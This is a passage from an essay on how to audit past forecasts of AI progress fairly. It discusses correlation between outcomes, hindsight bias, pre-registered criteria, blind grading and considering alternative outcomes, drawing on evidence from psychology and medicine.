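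The formula gives a rough correction for the 2022 tournament, where four AI outcomes would have favoured the domain experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1 if they had been independent. If we assume that r is 0.7, the four count as about 1.3 independent outcomes, and raising 65 to the power 1.3/4 reduces the ratio to about 4 to 1. Estimating r properly would take results from many separate periods, and a few years of fast progress in language models are closer to one period than to several.

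### What an auditor can do

Warning graders about hindsight bias is the easiest remedy, but *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a review that looks back on the 1975 experiments, reports that warnings have no discernible effect.

Written forecasts work much better against distorted memory, provided the auditor checks the document instead of relying on anyone's recollection. Fischhoff and Beyth's students had all written down their forecasts, but later misremembered them about as much as other students misjudged what they would have predicted. It also helps if forecasters record their reasons. Because Ajeya Cotra wrote down her assumptions, researchers could find the growth rate she had underestimated without having to guess her reasoning. However, an auditor with a written record may still think the outcome was obvious.

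Fixing the criteria beforehand limits the grader's freedom to decide what counts. The best evidence comes from medicine, where Kaplan and Irvin (2015) reviewed large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. Researchers then had to register that outcome in advance, and only two of the next 25 trials reported a benefit. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because other things changed over the same years. AI milestones are also harder to specify in advance than most trial outcomes, because someone writing in 2016 can't anticipate every odd way in which a system might meet one. For example, Scott Alexander and Vitor agreed on five exact scenes for their bet on AI image generation, but they still needed a judge to decide whether a basketball was red.

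Blind grading guards against bias from the grader's loyalties. Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2012) compared blind and non-blind assessors in 21 medical trials with yes-or-no outcomes, and found that the non-blind assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect on the odds by 36% on average. In an AI audit, one person could decide whether and when AI reached each milestone without seeing any forecasts, and a second could calculate the scores. This would also help when forecasters grade themselves. For example, someone who didn't know what *AI 2027* had predicted could have judged its ambiguous items. Blinding can't hide the outcome from the person who has to establish it, so it does little to reduce hindsight bias.

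The only remedy aimed directly at hindsight bias is to ask how things could have gone otherwise. Roese and Vohs describe a study in which physicians learned a patient's correct diagnosis and then judged how likely it had seemed. Those who first gave a reason for each competing diagnosis showed less hindsight bias, but still some.

Roese and Vohs say that asking people to think of alternative outcomes is consistently effective against hindsight bias, but Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it. The two findings may be compatible, since Guilbault and colleagues grouped all methods together and some may work better than others. Asking for many alternatives can also backfire, because people who struggle to think of them may conclude that the actual outcome was inevitable. Roese and Vohs therefore recommend asking for no more than two or three.

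Before looking at who forecast what, an auditor should write down how a milestone could have come earlier or later. Otherwise, she may think only of the alternatives that suit the forecasters she already trusts. For the olympiad gold of 2025, she could note that a harder set of problems might have delayed it by a year, and that one more point in 2024 would have brought DeepMind's systems to the gold threshold a year earlier.
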